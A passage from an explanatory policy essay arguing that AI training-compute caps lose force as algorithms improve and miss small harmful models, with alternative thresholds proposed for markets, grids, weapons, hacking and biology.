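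Better algorithms weaken caps more gradually. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a skill that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and 16 H100s could then train it in about a week. MIRI says more recent data suggest a much faster trend. A single invention can also bring years of progress at once. By the same estimate, the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of seven.

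Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting research into more efficient training and letting the technical body lower thresholds quickly in an emergency. These measures could keep a cap on general systems effective for longer. They are less relevant to Swift or the colluding traders, whose training compute was already thousands or billions of times below the lowest threshold.

### Why a lower cap would not solve the problem

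A training compute cap would catch Swift only if it were set below 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one H100 can perform in an hour. MIRI's researchers say that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computer hardware, so an ordinary computer could reach that threshold in three to ten hours. To enforce it, regulators would have to monitor millions of people who play games, edit videos or study machine learning.

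Finding the hardware would become impractical long before that. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well governments could enforce an agreement as the limit fell, and divides enforcement into controlling known chips, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. A few companies dominate the production of advanced AI chips, so governments could keep tracking new ones even under a low limit. Finding hidden chips gets much harder as the limit falls, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. Satellites can reliably detect sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The paper does not cover home graphics cards, such as the one that trained Swift.

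A low limit would restrict useful work more than harmful work. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimates the computation needed to run disinformation, targeted email fraud, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns with models of fewer than 30 billion weights. Nearly all the campaigns would run on hardware that people can buy freely, and ten old V100 chips would be enough for any of them. The legitimate tasks in Puri's comparison, such as predicting protein shapes, transcribing calls and recognising objects for self-driving cars, all needed more computation.

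Puri measured the computation needed to run these campaigns, not to train the models, and concedes that nobody has fully proved that such small models are good enough. The campaigns are also far less destructive than a global catastrophe. But the comparison shows that harmful tasks don't necessarily take more computation than useful ones, which is a basic difficulty for compute limits. The problem is also growing, since Puri found that the model size needed to reach a given test score had fallen about tenfold in a year, although developers may have tuned some models to do well on the tests.

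### Harms that need rules on reach and use

Regulators can choose a different measurement for each danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends matching a threshold to its purpose, for example by using test results when the aim is to prevent misuse of a dangerous ability. It also discusses thresholds based on how people use a model. For many narrow systems, the most useful measurement would be how much they can affect before a person can stop them.

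**Markets and infrastructure.** Knight Capital's router, the grid relays of 2003 and CrowdStrike's faulty file involved no training, so even a training compute cap of zero would not have covered them. Staged software updates, limits on trading positions and tested ways to disconnect equipment would work on both simple programs and learning agents. A grid regulator could require a safety case for any automated system able to disconnect more than, say, 500 megawatts. The right threshold would be debatable, but engineers could check whether a system exceeds it far more easily than they could estimate the software's intelligence.

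Compute thresholds would miss most AI weapons and nuclear warning systems, and the EU's threshold doesn't cover military systems at all. Governments could instead require independent evidence before anyone acts on an automated warning. They could also ban certain targets or types of weapon, as many countries want the Geneva talks to do.

**Hacking.** A training compute cap would help more with hacking, because the AI systems most capable of it are general models that took a great deal of training. Companies that run these models can also prevent some misuse through access controls and monitoring. Neither would stop somebody who had a capable small model on a private computer, and criminals won't comply with requirements to get a licence or submit a safety case. Defenders would have to protect the targets by fixing flaws quickly, separating important networks and replacing weak cryptography.

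In biology, a training compute cap might delay the most capable general advisers, and a domain-specific threshold might identify some specialised models. Neither would catch smaller tools. Controls on laboratories and on the supply of dangerous materials would apply regardless of how much compute a design had needed.
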